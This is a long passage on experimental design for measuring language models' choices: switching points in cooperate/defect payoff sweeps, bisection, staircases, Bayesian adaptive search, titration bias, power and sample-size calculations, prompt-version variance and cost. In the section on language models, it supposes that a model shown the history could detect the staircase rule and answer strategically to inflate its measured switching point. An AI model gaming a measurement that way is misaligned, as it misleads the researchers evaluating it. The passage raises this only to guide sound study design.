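In tests of the portfolios' content, every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and preferences were rarely circular. Transitivity scores were at least 0.957 for every model except Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 0.857.

The models did much worse when a change should have made no difference. When both options were the same portfolio, most models almost always chose the same label. When the portfolios differed, position determined none of the seven open-weight models' 1,260 choices in which one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It determined 14% of their choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of their choices between portfolios that the model's own estimated preferences rated as equal.

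The last test added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two. In a random utility model with fixed utilities, adding it should leave the odds between the first two unchanged, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Gemma 4's score of 0.12 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in those odds, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.92 corresponds to a 17% change.

The index on which Gemma looks far less stable depends on steepness (κ) as well as on how much preferences move. Dividing the change in log-odds by κ gives the shift in value, in percentage points of return. This shift is about 1.8 points for Gemma and 4.2 for Llama, which makes Llama the less stable model. The conversion is rough because each score averages many choices. Experimenters comparing the stability of two models should report how far the switching point moved as well as how much the odds changed.

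### Placing later questions with pilot estimates

Buchanan and Foster also propose a two-wave design. The first wave asks a broad, balanced set of questions to produce rough estimates. The second concentrates on questions that should be close calls according to those estimates, and repeats them more often. This works because choices near 50% are the most informative, as the comparison of A and B showed.

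The five-rung data set for agent A could serve as a first wave. Another 100 calls spread over the same rungs would reduce the standard error of T* from 0.061 to 0.043. Putting all 100 at the estimated switching point of 3.95 would reduce it to 0.036. But calls at a single rung provide little information about the steepness k, so a second wave that also needs to estimate k should place rungs on both sides of the switching point. Buchanan and Foster likewise recommend that the second wave keep varying risk and return independently.

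They asked every model the same questions the same number of times rather than running a second wave themselves. This is less efficient but makes the models easier to compare. Agents A and B are similar enough to share a second wave, but if two models' switching points were far apart, the best rungs for one would be nearly useless for the other.

Using earlier answers to choose later questions also biases the estimates when samples are small. *Estimating psychometric functions from adaptive designs* (2022) shows that this bias especially affects the estimate of steepness, and that the estimates keep their usual properties in large samples.

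## Searching adaptively for the switching point

A fixed sweep makes many of its calls at payoffs where the agent's answer is nearly certain. An adaptive search avoids this by using the answers so far to choose the next payoff. Bisection, staircases and Bayesian methods all work this way. Below are examples of each on agent A with T between 3 and 5.

### Bisection

Bisection keeps an interval that should contain the switching point and halves it after each answer:

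1. Start with a low T at which the agent cooperates and a high T at which it defects.
2. Ask about the midpoint.
3. If the agent cooperates, make the midpoint the new lower end. If it defects, make it the new upper end.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the interval is narrow enough.

If agent A always cooperated below 3.9 and always defected above it, the search would run like this:

| Call | T | Answer | Remaining interval |
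|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Defects | 3 to 4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | Cooperates | 3.5 to 4 |
| 3 | 3.75 | Cooperates | 3.75 to 4 |
| 4 | 3.875 | Cooperates | 3.875 to 4 |
| 5 | 3.9375 | Defects | 3.875 to 3.9375 |

Five calls narrow the range from 2 points to 0.0625. A fixed sweep would need 31 rungs between 3 and 5 for the same resolution. Bisection therefore works very well for models that switch sharply, as most frontier models did in the price-list study by Mikaelson and colleagues.

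The search works badly for an agent that switches gradually. With a steepness of 4, A cooperates 40% of the time at T = 4. If A cooperates on the first call, the search discards everything below 4, including the true switching point, and later answers cannot recover it. All five answers send the search in the right direction only about 9% of the time. The final estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.27 points, almost as large as the gap between A and B.

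### Making bisection tolerate noise

The simplest fix is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) shows that the number of repetitions that guarantees a correct result grows with the inverse square of the distance between the agent's choice probability and 50%. At T = 4, a majority vote over 25 calls would be wrong about 16% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 67 calls. At T = 3.9375, reaching 5% would take about 480 calls.

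Mistakes this close to the switching point do little harm. A wrong majority at T = 3.9375 would move the final estimate by only 0.06 points. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, build this tolerance into the search, which only has to find a point where the probability is within a margin ε of the target. With a target of 50% and a margin of 10 percentage points, any payoff between 3.8 and 4.0 would be good enough for agent A.

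Their method starts with a Bayesian search that never rules anything out. The search gives every part of the range equal weight, tests the median, and then multiplies the weight on the side the answer points to by 1 + 2ε and the weight on the other side by 1 − 2ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and A gives the misleading answer at T = 4. The weight above 4 rises from 50% to 60%, and the median moves to 4.17. If A defects there, the median moves back to 4.03, and if A defects again, it moves to 3.87, so two typical answers are enough to undo the mistake.

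In Gretta and Price's experiments, the full method needed fewer samples than simple repetition when there were at least 1,000 rungs, and 2.3 times fewer when there were a billion. A payoff sweep rarely has more than a few dozen rungs, so these results give little reason to expect a large saving. For a short search, repetition has the advantage of giving the experimenter a cooperation rate to inspect at each payoff.

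### Staircases

A staircase moves one rung at a time:

1. Start at a rough guess for the switching point.
2. Ask one question at the current rung.
3. If the agent cooperates, raise T by one rung. If it defects, lower T by one rung.
4. Stop after a set number of reversals (changes of direction) and average the payoffs at which they occurred.

Here is an invented run on agent A, starting at 4.6 with rungs 0.2 apart (C for cooperate, D for defect):

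| Call | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Answer | D | D | D | C | D | D | C | D | C | C | D |

The direction changes at 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.0, 3.8 and 4.2, which average 4.0. A misleading answer sets a staircase back by only a step or two, because the next answers correct it. The staircase settles around the 50% point, where steps up and steps down are equally likely. Over a long run with these rungs, about 91% of the calls to A would fall between 3.6 and 4.2.

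*Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) describes a family of rules for hearing tests that settle at other points. The popular two-down, one-up rule lowers the volume after two correct answers in a row and raises it after one mistake. It settles where steps up and down are equally likely, which happens when the chance of two correct answers in a row is 50%. If p is the chance of one correct answer, then p² = 0.5, so p is about 70.7%.

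In a payoff sweep, defecting becomes more likely as T rises, so the equivalent rule lowers T after two defections in a row and raises it after one cooperation. For agent A, the rule would settle at T = 4.12, where A defects 70.7% of the time. For an agent with the same switching point but half the steepness, it would settle at T = 4.34. The two agents would seem to have different switching points although they differ only in steepness, so the simple rule is better for comparing switching points.

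The mirror-image rule, which raises T after two cooperations and lowers it after one defection, would settle at 3.68 for agent A. Running both rules also gives an estimate of the steepness, k. A's switching point is 3.9, the midpoint of 3.68 and 4.12. On a logistic curve, the distance between those two values is 1.76/k, so k = 4.

**Step size.** Levitt recommends starting with large steps, then reducing them. Making the first step twice the ideal size makes the search about 25% less efficient, but making it half the ideal size leaves the search almost useless, because the staircase may take too long to reach the right region. In theory, the step on call n should be 0.5/(bn), where b is the slope of the curve at its midpoint. Agent A's slope is 1 per point of T, so its steps would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.17 and so on. Halving the step once, after the third run of moves in the same direction, works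 nearly as well if the experimenter already has a reasonable idea of the curve.

**Stopping.** The usual advice is to continue for at least six or eight reversals and average an even number of them, so that peaks and valleys count equally. Levitt reports that in experiments of fewer than 30 trials, this average was more efficient than a maximum-likelihood fit. But an agent that ignores the payoffs can still meet this stopping rule. It reverses the staircase on about half of its calls, so it reaches eight reversals after about 17 calls, and the resulting estimate mostly reflects where the search began.

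**Interleaving.** Interleaving two staircases, one starting at T = 3.2 and the other at T = 4.8, helps to expose this problem. They should meet if the agent has a single switching point, and will often stay apart if it answers at random. *Psychophysics with children* describes a study that interleaved two staircases of 32 trials each and added 16 very easy "catch" trials. In a payoff sweep, the comprehension question at T = 2.5 and a question at T = 5.9 could serve as catch trials. Because T = 2.5 is deliberately below R, the experimenter should ask that question outside the staircase.

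### Titration bias

Psychologists who study choice often call this kind of procedure titration. A subject chooses repeatedly between a standard reward and an adjustable one. The adjustable reward shrinks when the subject chooses it and grows when the subject chooses the standard one. The experimenter then takes the average size of the adjustable reward as the subject's indifference point. *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments* (Steele-Feldman and Anderson, 2013) showed that this average can be wrong even when the subject favors neither option.

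Suppose the standard reward is 3 units and the subject chooses each option with a probability proportional to its reward, so the true indifference point is 3. When the adjustable reward is 2, the subject chooses the standard 3/5 of the time, or 60%, so the adjustable reward tends to rise. When it is 4, the subject chooses it 4/7 of the time, or 57%, so it tends to fall. The tendency to return to 3 is weaker from above than from below, so the adjustable reward moves further above 3 than below it, and its average ends up above 3. Steele-Feldman and Anderson call this robust titration bias. They also describe a residual bias, which arises because a reward can't fall below zero but can rise without limit.

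They treated the adjustable reward as a random walk in which the chance of each step depends only on the current value. This let them calculate its long-run average and prove which combinations of preferences and choice rules produce the robust bias. A subject that always chose the better option would show no bias. They then simulated subjects that learn from experience. One comparison used 100 experiments of 300,000 blocks of trials for each data point. Subjects with long memories showed more bias because they were still responding to old rewards after the experimenter had changed them.

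Real animals also show the bias. Steele-Feldman and Anderson cite an experiment that measured an indifference point about 15% too high and another, on starlings, that measured one about 33% too high. But two experiments found consistent errors in the opposite direction, which the models could not explain.

Agent A's logistic curve is symmetric, so a staircase with equal steps has no consistent bias, but it can still be biased if the switching point lies near the edge of the range. For example, if an agent has T* = 3.2 and k = 4, a staircase with rungs 0.2 apart and a lowest rung of 3.1 (because T must stay above R) would visit payoffs that average 3.29 in the long run. Percentage steps cause a different problem. Raising T by 10% and then lowering it by 10% leaves it 1% below where it started, and in the simulations, such steps usually made the estimated reward too low.

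Fitting a choice curve to all the answers avoids these biases, because the fit depends on how the agent answered at each payoff, not on how often the staircase tested that payoff. Adaptive data can still bias the fit when the sample is small, mainly in the curve's steepness. An experimenter can check the whole procedure by running it on simulated agents with known switching points.

### Bayesian methods

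A Bayesian search keeps a probability for every plausible choice curve:

1. List possible pairs of T* and k, and give each pair a starting probability.
2. For each payoff the search could use next, calculate how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about T* and k.
3. Ask about the payoff with the largest expected reduction.
4. Multiply the probability of each pair by the probability it gave to the agent's actual answer, then rescale so that the total is 1.
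5. Repeat from step 2 until the range of likely values for T* is narrow enough.

*NEST* (Bruin, Kosinka and Tursun, 2024) traces how these methods developed. QUEST (1983) sets each question at the most probable threshold. The psi method (1999) chooses the question that should leave the least uncertainty, as in step 3. QUEST+ (2017) extends psi to questions with more than two possible answers, so a refusal could count as a third answer.

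The expected reduction in uncertainty has a simple form, which Fukuda and Inoue (2026) use to design questionnaires in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*:

information gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, given T* and k)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term is the experimenter's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the experimenter already knew the agent's curve. A question is therefore most useful when each possible curve makes one answer highly likely, but that answer differs between curves.

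For agent A, suppose the experimenter knows that k = 4 and considers every T* between 3 and 5 equally likely. A question at T = 4 has an expected gain of 0.45 bits, compared with 0.34 at T = 3.5 or 4.5 and 0.13 at either end of the range. The search therefore starts at the midpoint, as bisection would. If A gives the misleading answer, the probability that T* is above 4 rises from 50% to 83%. Later questions can still bring the search back below 4, because values there keep a 17% probability.

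A variant called psi-marginal chooses questions to gain information only about the quantities the experimenter cares about, such as T*, and treats the others as nuisance parameters. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with QUEST+ and a neural network trained to choose questions. All three estimated threshold and slope about equally well. When the goal was to measure lapse and guess rates, QUEST+ did worse because it kept choosing questions informative about the threshold and slope. The neural network, when given that goal, chose extreme values, where a wrong answer is clearly a lapse.

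### Comparisons of the methods

The most relevant recent study, *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026), simulated a fixed sweep and five Bayesian methods with 60, 90 or 120 trials, running each simulation 2,000 times. When performance rose steadily with the strength of the stimulus, every Bayesian method had a median bias below 1%, while the fixed sweep's was above 3.5%. With 120 trials, psi-marginal, one of the Bayesian methods, was 3.6 times as precise as the fixed sweep. With 60 trials, it was about as precise as the original psi method was with 120.

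The fixed sweep had a difficult task in these simulations because its nine levels had to cover a 3,000-fold range. The researchers chose this range so that the test would work for both healthy and impaired vision. They acknowledge that a typical experiment would place its levels closer to the likely threshold.

The same comparison on agent A gives a smaller advantage. If k is known, the information a call provides about T* is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of cooperating. Calls average 31% of the maximum information in the earlier eight-rung sweep from 3.1 to 5.9, 66% in the second-pass sweep with rungs every 0.1 from 3.55 to 4.65, and 83% in a long staircase with steps of 0.2. An adaptive search therefore saves many calls compared with a wide sweep, but far fewer compared with a sweep that a first pass has already centered.

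*Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* compares QUEST with a staircase for measuring people's sense of smell. It reports that QUEST's thresholds were more stable between sessions and took slightly less time to measure. But QUEST presented the strongest odor sooner, which may have dulled participants' sense of smell for later trials.

### What differs for language models

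Language models don't have this problem if each call starts a new conversation. Then there is also no need for the carry-over check that Levitt describes for people, which interleaves one staircase whose trials always follow a positive answer with another whose trials always follow a negative one.

An experimenter who keeps the history in the prompt loses this advantage and also exposes the search to the model. Levitt warns that people who notice the rule can anticipate the next stimulus and adjust their answers. In a payoff staircase, a model might detect that cooperating raises the next temptation payoff, T. It could then cooperate until T was very high and defect only at the end, making its switching point look much higher than it is.

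A staircase of 40 calls is also slow, because each call depends on the previous answer, while a provider can usually process 40 separate conversations at once. A few adaptive rounds are therefore more practical than single steps. The first round could consist of five calls at each of eight rungs, and each later round could consist of ten calls at each of three payoffs where the current fit predicts cooperation rates of about 25%, 50% and 75%. For agent A, these payoffs would be near 4.17, 3.9 and 3.63. Buchanan and Foster propose the shortest version of this approach, a two-wave design.

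Each round should present the options in both orders equally often, because an adaptive search concentrates its calls where option order has the most influence. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that many models express indifference by always choosing the option labeled "A", and that averaging over both orders turns these answers into an even split. If a staircase always listed cooperation first and the model chose the first option whenever it was nearly indifferent, the staircase would keep raising T until the model clearly preferred to defect.

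But averaging hides the cause. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a deadline and a choice of investments, only one of which would pay out in time. The model chose the wrong one 47% to 53% of the time, and they traced this to the positions of the options, not to uncertainty. An adaptive search would treat such a near-even split as a switching point, which is another reason to check each order separately.

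When an agent doesn't answer a question, Fukuda and Inoue leave the probabilities unchanged. They also multiply each question's expected information by the estimated chance of getting an answer, which keeps the search from repeatedly choosing questions that the agent is likely to refuse. This weighting doesn't correct the bias that arises if an agent mostly refuses when it would otherwise have defected.

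### Starting with a coarse sweep

An adaptive search assumes that the agent switches only once, and this is its biggest risk. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose and then fell as its partner's similarity score increased, crossing 50% twice. A staircase on that score would raise it after a defection and lower it after a cooperation. Starting from 0%, the staircase would climb to the first crossing, stay there, and miss the second. If it started at 100%, where Haiku always defected, it would stay at 100%.

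Bayesian methods can fail just as badly. Chopin and colleagues simulated people whose performance improved and then declined as the stimulus became stronger. The median bias exceeded 4,000%, even with 120 trials, when the methods used a curve that only rises, but fell below 5% when they allowed for a decline. When performance did only rise, allowing for a decline barely worsened psi-marginal's estimates with 120 trials.

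The more flexible curve made some methods worse at recognizing random answers. The fixed sweep reported a measurable threshold for more than half of the simulated people who were only guessing, and the original psi method did so for more than a fifth. The rate for psi-marginal was about 4% with 60 trials and 0.15% with 120.

An experimenter should therefore begin with a coarse sweep over the whole range and look at the results before choosing a search method. Checking the results matters because all the Bayesian methods in these simulations began with 12 fixed trials across a wide range and still failed when their assumed curve shape was wrong. If the coarse sweep shows one clear crossing, the search can concentrate there. If it shows two, each needs its own search. If the curve is flat or erratic, a fixed sweep with more calls is safer.

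Reserving some later calls for payoffs far from the current estimate gives further protection. Bruin and colleagues choose half of their first questions at random and gradually reduce that share to 5%. *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018), an early platform for running psychology experiments on artificial agents, used a staircase in which about a third of the trials returned to a randomly chosen difficulty level that the agent had already reached. Those trials can reveal a change at the easier levels, but the random calls must cover the whole range of payoffs to find a second crossing beyond the first.

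## Computing how many calls a comparison needs

The number of calls needed to tell two agents apart depends on the gap between their switching points, the steepness of their choice curves and the payoffs they face. An experimenter can estimate this number in advance from the variance of each estimated switching point.

### The variance of a switching point

The earlier comparison of A and B near indifference gave k²δ²·p(1 − p) as the strength of the evidence from one call about a small difference δ between two switching points, where p is the probability of cooperating. The factor multiplying δ² is the information that one call provides about T*:

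information per call = k²·p(1 − p)

The information from independent calls adds up, and the variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the total:

variance of T* ≈ 1 / (k² Σ p(1 − p))

Here Σ means the sum over all the calls. For the 100 invented calls to agent A at five rungs, this gives a standard error of 0.061, the same as the delta method gives.

The formula assumes k is known. Estimating k as well makes little difference if the payoffs lie evenly on both sides of the switching point, but can greatly increase the variance if they all lie on one side.

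### Calls needed to separate A and B

The variance of the estimated gap is the sum of the two agents' variances. The estimated gap is statistically significant at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap D has an 80% chance of producing a significant result (80% power) when D equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the same multiple to state the smallest change in a model's behavior that a test can reliably detect.

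If each agent answers n calls at its own switching point, p(1 − p) is 1/4, each variance is 4/(k²n), and the variance of the gap is 8/(k²n). Setting D equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × 8 / (k²D²) ≈ 63 / (k²D²)

For A and B, k is 4 and D is 0.3, so k²D² is 1.44 and each agent needs about 44 calls. Other placements need more:

| Where the calls go | Calls per model |
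|---|---|
| At each agent's own switching point | about 44 |
| Where each agent cooperates 25%, 50% and 75% of the time | about 52 |
| Evenly from T = 3 to T = 6 | about 130 |
| Only at T = 5 | about 530 |

The figure of 130 follows from the shape of the curve. Cooperation falls from nearly 100% to nearly 0% at a rate of k·p(1 − p), so the total area under p(1 − p) is about 1/k. With k = 4, the average of p(1 − p) over a range 3 points wide is about 1/(3 × 4) = 1/12. That is a third of the maximum of 1/4, so the sweep takes three times as many calls.

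The number of calls for T = 5 comes from directly comparing the two cooperation rates, 1.2% and 3.9%. It equals 2.80² times the sum of p(1 − p) for the two rates, divided by the square of their difference. Even with that many calls, the rates at T = 5 alone can't show which agent has the higher switching point.

An experimenter who doesn't yet know where the switching points are can't place every call there. *On the theoretical error bound for estimating psychometric functions* reports that, for simulated observers, trial placement made the variance of the estimated threshold seven times the theoretical minimum. At that efficiency, A and B would need about 300 calls each. The three-payoff design is a good compromise once a first pass has located the curves. *Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (2026) found that three fixed levels were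 enough to estimate both threshold and steepness for each individual when one statistical model was fitted to everyone.

Higher power takes more calls. Kaplan multiplies the smallest detectable change by 1.16 for 90% power and by 1.29 for 95%. Detecting the same gap therefore takes 1.16² or 1.29² times as many calls, which raises the 44 calls for A and B to about 59 or 73.

Some of Kaplan's results fit the advice to test near 50%, because the test detected smaller changes there when measured in log-odds, the scale used with k and T*. When one model gave the desired answer 96.6% of the time, 30 questions with six paraphrases each could detect a change of 3.2 percentage points, or about 0.7 in log-odds. For another model at about 63%, the smallest detectable change was 8.3 points, or about 0.3 in log-odds. The order differs between the two scales because a percentage point represents a larger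 change in tendency near 100% than near 50%.

### Smaller gaps and flatter curves

Halving the gap quadruples the number of calls, and so does halving the steepness. This table gives the calls per model when each agent plays at its own switching point:

| Gap D | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 175/4 ≈ 44 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 44 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 698 | 175 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 1,570 | 393 |

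The smallest call counts are too low, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that fails with so few calls. Using so few calls also requires the experimenter to know the switching points almost exactly, which is harder when the curve is steep.

These calculations all assume that standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, checked this assumption on ten models. The models rated how monetary gains and losses would feel and chose between gambles and sure amounts. Each model had 60 simulated participants, each a separate series of calls with its own random selection of trials.

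Marks and Vollberg repeatedly drew samples of 5 to 60 participants from the data and measured how much the estimates varied at each size. They did the same with 10 to 80 ratings or 18 to 78 choices per participant. Halving a sample should raise the standard error by 41% under the square-root rule, and the median increase was 44% to 46%.

Individual results ranged from a 7% decrease to a 92% increase. Much of this spread probably comes from the check, which used only 50 or 100 resamples at each size. A standard error calculated from 50 resamples is uncertain by about 10%.

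Doubling the design would have reduced the standard error by a median of only 0.5% of the estimated value, though by 15.9% for one choice parameter, and they settled on 30 participants. However, all the resampled data came from one version of the prompts, so the analysis couldn't show how much the estimates would change with different wording.

### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

With enough calls, an experimenter can measure the gap between two agents on one prompt as precisely as they like. But the gap may be different on another prompt version, meaning a different wording, option order, labelling or language for the same payoffs. Suppose the gap varies across versions with a standard deviation of s. If the experimenter uses V versions and makes m calls to each model on each version, all near the switching points, then

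variance of the gap ≈ s²/V + 8/(k²Vm)

More calls on the same versions reduce only the second term, so the standard error can't fall below s/√V. These are the standard errors for A and B if s is 0.2:

| Prompt versions | 44 calls per model | 1,000 calls per model | Unlimited calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| 11 | 0.122 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 44 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

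Detecting a gap of 0.3 with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.107 or less. With one version, the narrowest possible 95% interval around an estimate of 0.3 runs from −0.09 to 0.69, so the experimenter can't be confident which agent has the higher switching point.

If the experimenter ignores s, more calls make false alarms more likely. Suppose two agents have no average gap, but s is 0.2. A test on one prompt that accounts only for the randomness of the answers would report a difference about 36% of the time with 44 calls per model and 83% with 1,000. The gap on that prompt is real, but the experimenter would be wrong to expect it on others.

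Messing (2026) demonstrated the same problem in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Three language-model judges evaluated the same matches using five versions of the prompt. With 2,000 matches, a 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time, because the interval had narrowed around the result for that judge and prompt.

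Researchers who take only one answer per prompt can make the opposite mistake and attribute random variation between answers to the wording of the prompt, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out.

The next table shows how many versions A and B need for 80% power, again with s = 0.2:

| Calls per model on each version | Versions | Total calls per model |
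|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 |
| 10 | 8 | 80 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |

Three versions would never be enough. The table also assumes the experimenter knows s in advance. If s is estimated from the same data, each design needs about two more versions, so ten calls on each of ten versions would be a reasonable plan.

A few repeats are still useful. For A and B, the two terms in the variance formula are equal at about 12 calls per version. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of versions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from ordinary benchmarks, where each question corresponds to a prompt version. Asking every question twice reduced the variance by a third and asking four times by half, but no number of repeats could reduce it by more than two thirds.

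The value of s has to come from a pilot study. Suppose the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.224 across versions, with 50 calls per model on each. Its variance is 0.05, of which 8/(16 × 50) = 0.01 comes from random answers. The remaining 0.04 is s², so s is 0.2. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend fitting a single statistical model that separates such sources of variation.

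Sometimes s is small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Most of the variance came from differences between questions.

Versions also have to be reasonably independent. In a payoff sweep, six rewordings of one story about two companies are weaker evidence than six different stories. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest and had a model paraphrase each one six times, but counted them as 30 independent questions rather than 180. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading test three times too small.

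### Giving both models the same versions

If a wording makes both agents more cooperative, its effect partly cancels when the experimenter subtracts one switching point from the other. Suppose wording shifts each agent's switching point with a standard deviation of u, and the two agents' shifts have a correlation of r. If both agents get the same versions, then

s² = 2u²(1 − r)

With u = 0.2 and r = 0.5, s is 0.2. If each agent got its own versions, the shifts would be unrelated and s would be 0.28. At ten calls per version, the number of versions in the table would rise from 8 to 12.

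Miller recommends this kind of pairing for all model comparisons. (In one worked example, Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the figures given imply a half. The correction would lower the example's sample size from 969 questions to about 730.)

Pairing works best when combined with repeated calls. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated the smallest statistically significant difference between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. It was 11 percentage points with neither method, 8 points with either one, and 2 to 4 points with both. Repeated calls helped so much because the models' random variation was usually larger than the variation between questions that remained after pairing.

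### Comparing many models

Ten models form 45 pairs. If none of them differed, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two false alarms on average. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten models with the same steepness as A and B, detecting a given 0.3-point gap with 80% power would then take 94 calls per model instead of 44. For 25 models, which form 300 pairs, it would take 118. The number grows slowly because each model's calls serve for all its comparisons. (These figures leave out variation between prompt versions.)

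The Python library *evalci* (2026) tests every pair and offers two corrections less strict than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it limits the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, which suits an exploratory search for models worth studying further.

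Giving each model a single error bar is simpler but can mislead. Wang notes that two similar models may answer the same questions similarly, so the uncertainty in their difference is smaller than their separate error bars suggest. Error bars can also be too narrow. Messing reanalyzed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard of 17 models working on command-line tasks, using results from six sets of supporting software. The published intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models, but after accounting for differences in the software, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

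### Stopping early

Checking the results after every batch of calls and stopping at the first significant difference also raises the false-alarm rate. Five equally spaced checks at the 5% level raise it to about 14%. An experimenter can avoid this by planning five checks and testing each at the 1% level. A and B would then need at most about 65 calls each, and often fewer because the experiment could stop early.

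*CELEUS* (2026) uses anytime-valid intervals, which keep their stated coverage no matter when the analyst stops making calls. They are wider than ordinary intervals after the same number of calls, so they are most useful when the analyst can't plan in advance when to check the results.

An experiment can also stop when its estimate is precise enough, whether or not it shows a difference. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a Bayesian version that stops when the interval of likely values is narrower than a chosen width. For A and B on one prompt, an interval of ±0.1 would take about 190 calls per model. According to the paper, choosing test items adaptively, or changes in the model during testing, can make the decision to stop invalid. The interval must also include the variation between prompt versions, or the experiment may stop with a precise answer that applies to only one wording.

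### Showing that two models do not differ

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that two models are the same. If the true gap were 0.1, an experiment with 44 calls per model would miss it about 85% of the time.

An equivalence test checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The usual method, two one-sided tests, must reject both that the gap is at or above the margin and that it is at or below minus the margin. Running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that a claim of equivalence therefore has its own sample-size requirement.

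For two agents with exactly the same switching point, 80% power takes about

n = 69 / (k² × margin²)

calls per model. With k = 4, a margin of 0.3 takes 48 calls, and a margin of 0.1 takes about 430. If the true gap is 0.05, showing that it is within 0.1 takes about 1,240. Prompt variation makes equivalence much harder to establish. If s is 0.2, a margin of 0.1 needs at least 35 prompt versions, even with unlimited calls.

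The margin should reflect the smallest difference that matters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs among eight top-scoring models with a margin of 5 percentage points, because the gap to the next group of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reports results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see how much the choice matters. In a payoff sweep, a margin below about 0.09 would make little sense for agents that answer with one bfloat16 token, because batch noise alone could move the switching point that far.

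A difference between two models can be statistically significant and still small enough for them to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each of 12 models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same kinds of puzzles. All 12 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points, but four also showed statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points.

Kaplan reports the smallest margin at which the result would pass, rather than a simple pass or fail. For example, an estimated gap of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.05 has a 90% interval from −0.06 to 0.10, so the smallest margin is 0.10. Kaplan also sampled every model twice under identical conditions to check the false-alarm rate. On the self-interest questions, 2 of 40 such comparisons showed a significant difference, which is the 5% expected by chance.

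### The cost in calls and tokens

The cost of a single call is

c = (prompt tokens × input price) + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

For M models, the total cost is

total = M × V × m × c + V × w

where w is the cost of writing and checking one prompt version. As an invented example, suppose the prompt has 300 tokens and the answer 5, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. For two models, ten calls on each of ten versions makes 200 calls:

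| Reasoning tokens per call | Cost per call | Cost of 200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.0003 | $0.07 |
| 1,000 | $0.0053 | $1.07 |
| 8,000 | $0.0403 | $8.07 |

Preparing the versions may cost more than the calls. For two models, the number of calls per version that gives the most precision for the money is

m = √(8/(k²s²) × w/(2c))

If a version costs $1 to prepare and each call uses 1,000 reasoning tokens, m is about 34. Seven versions would then be enough, and the total cost would fall from about $11 to $9.50. If new versions cost nothing, one call per version would be best.

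Extra calls bring diminishing returns. For a safety benchmark, Messing projected that moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. Most of the benefit came from adding judges, which a payoff sweep doesn't need if the agent answers with a single letter.

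Longer reasoning can reduce the number of calls needed if it makes the choice curve steeper, as it did for Gemini in Kundu and colleagues' similarity experiment. Doubling the steepness k cuts the required calls to a quarter. But in the price example, 1,000 reasoning tokens make each call about 16 times as expensive, so k would have to quadruple for the experiment to cost the same.

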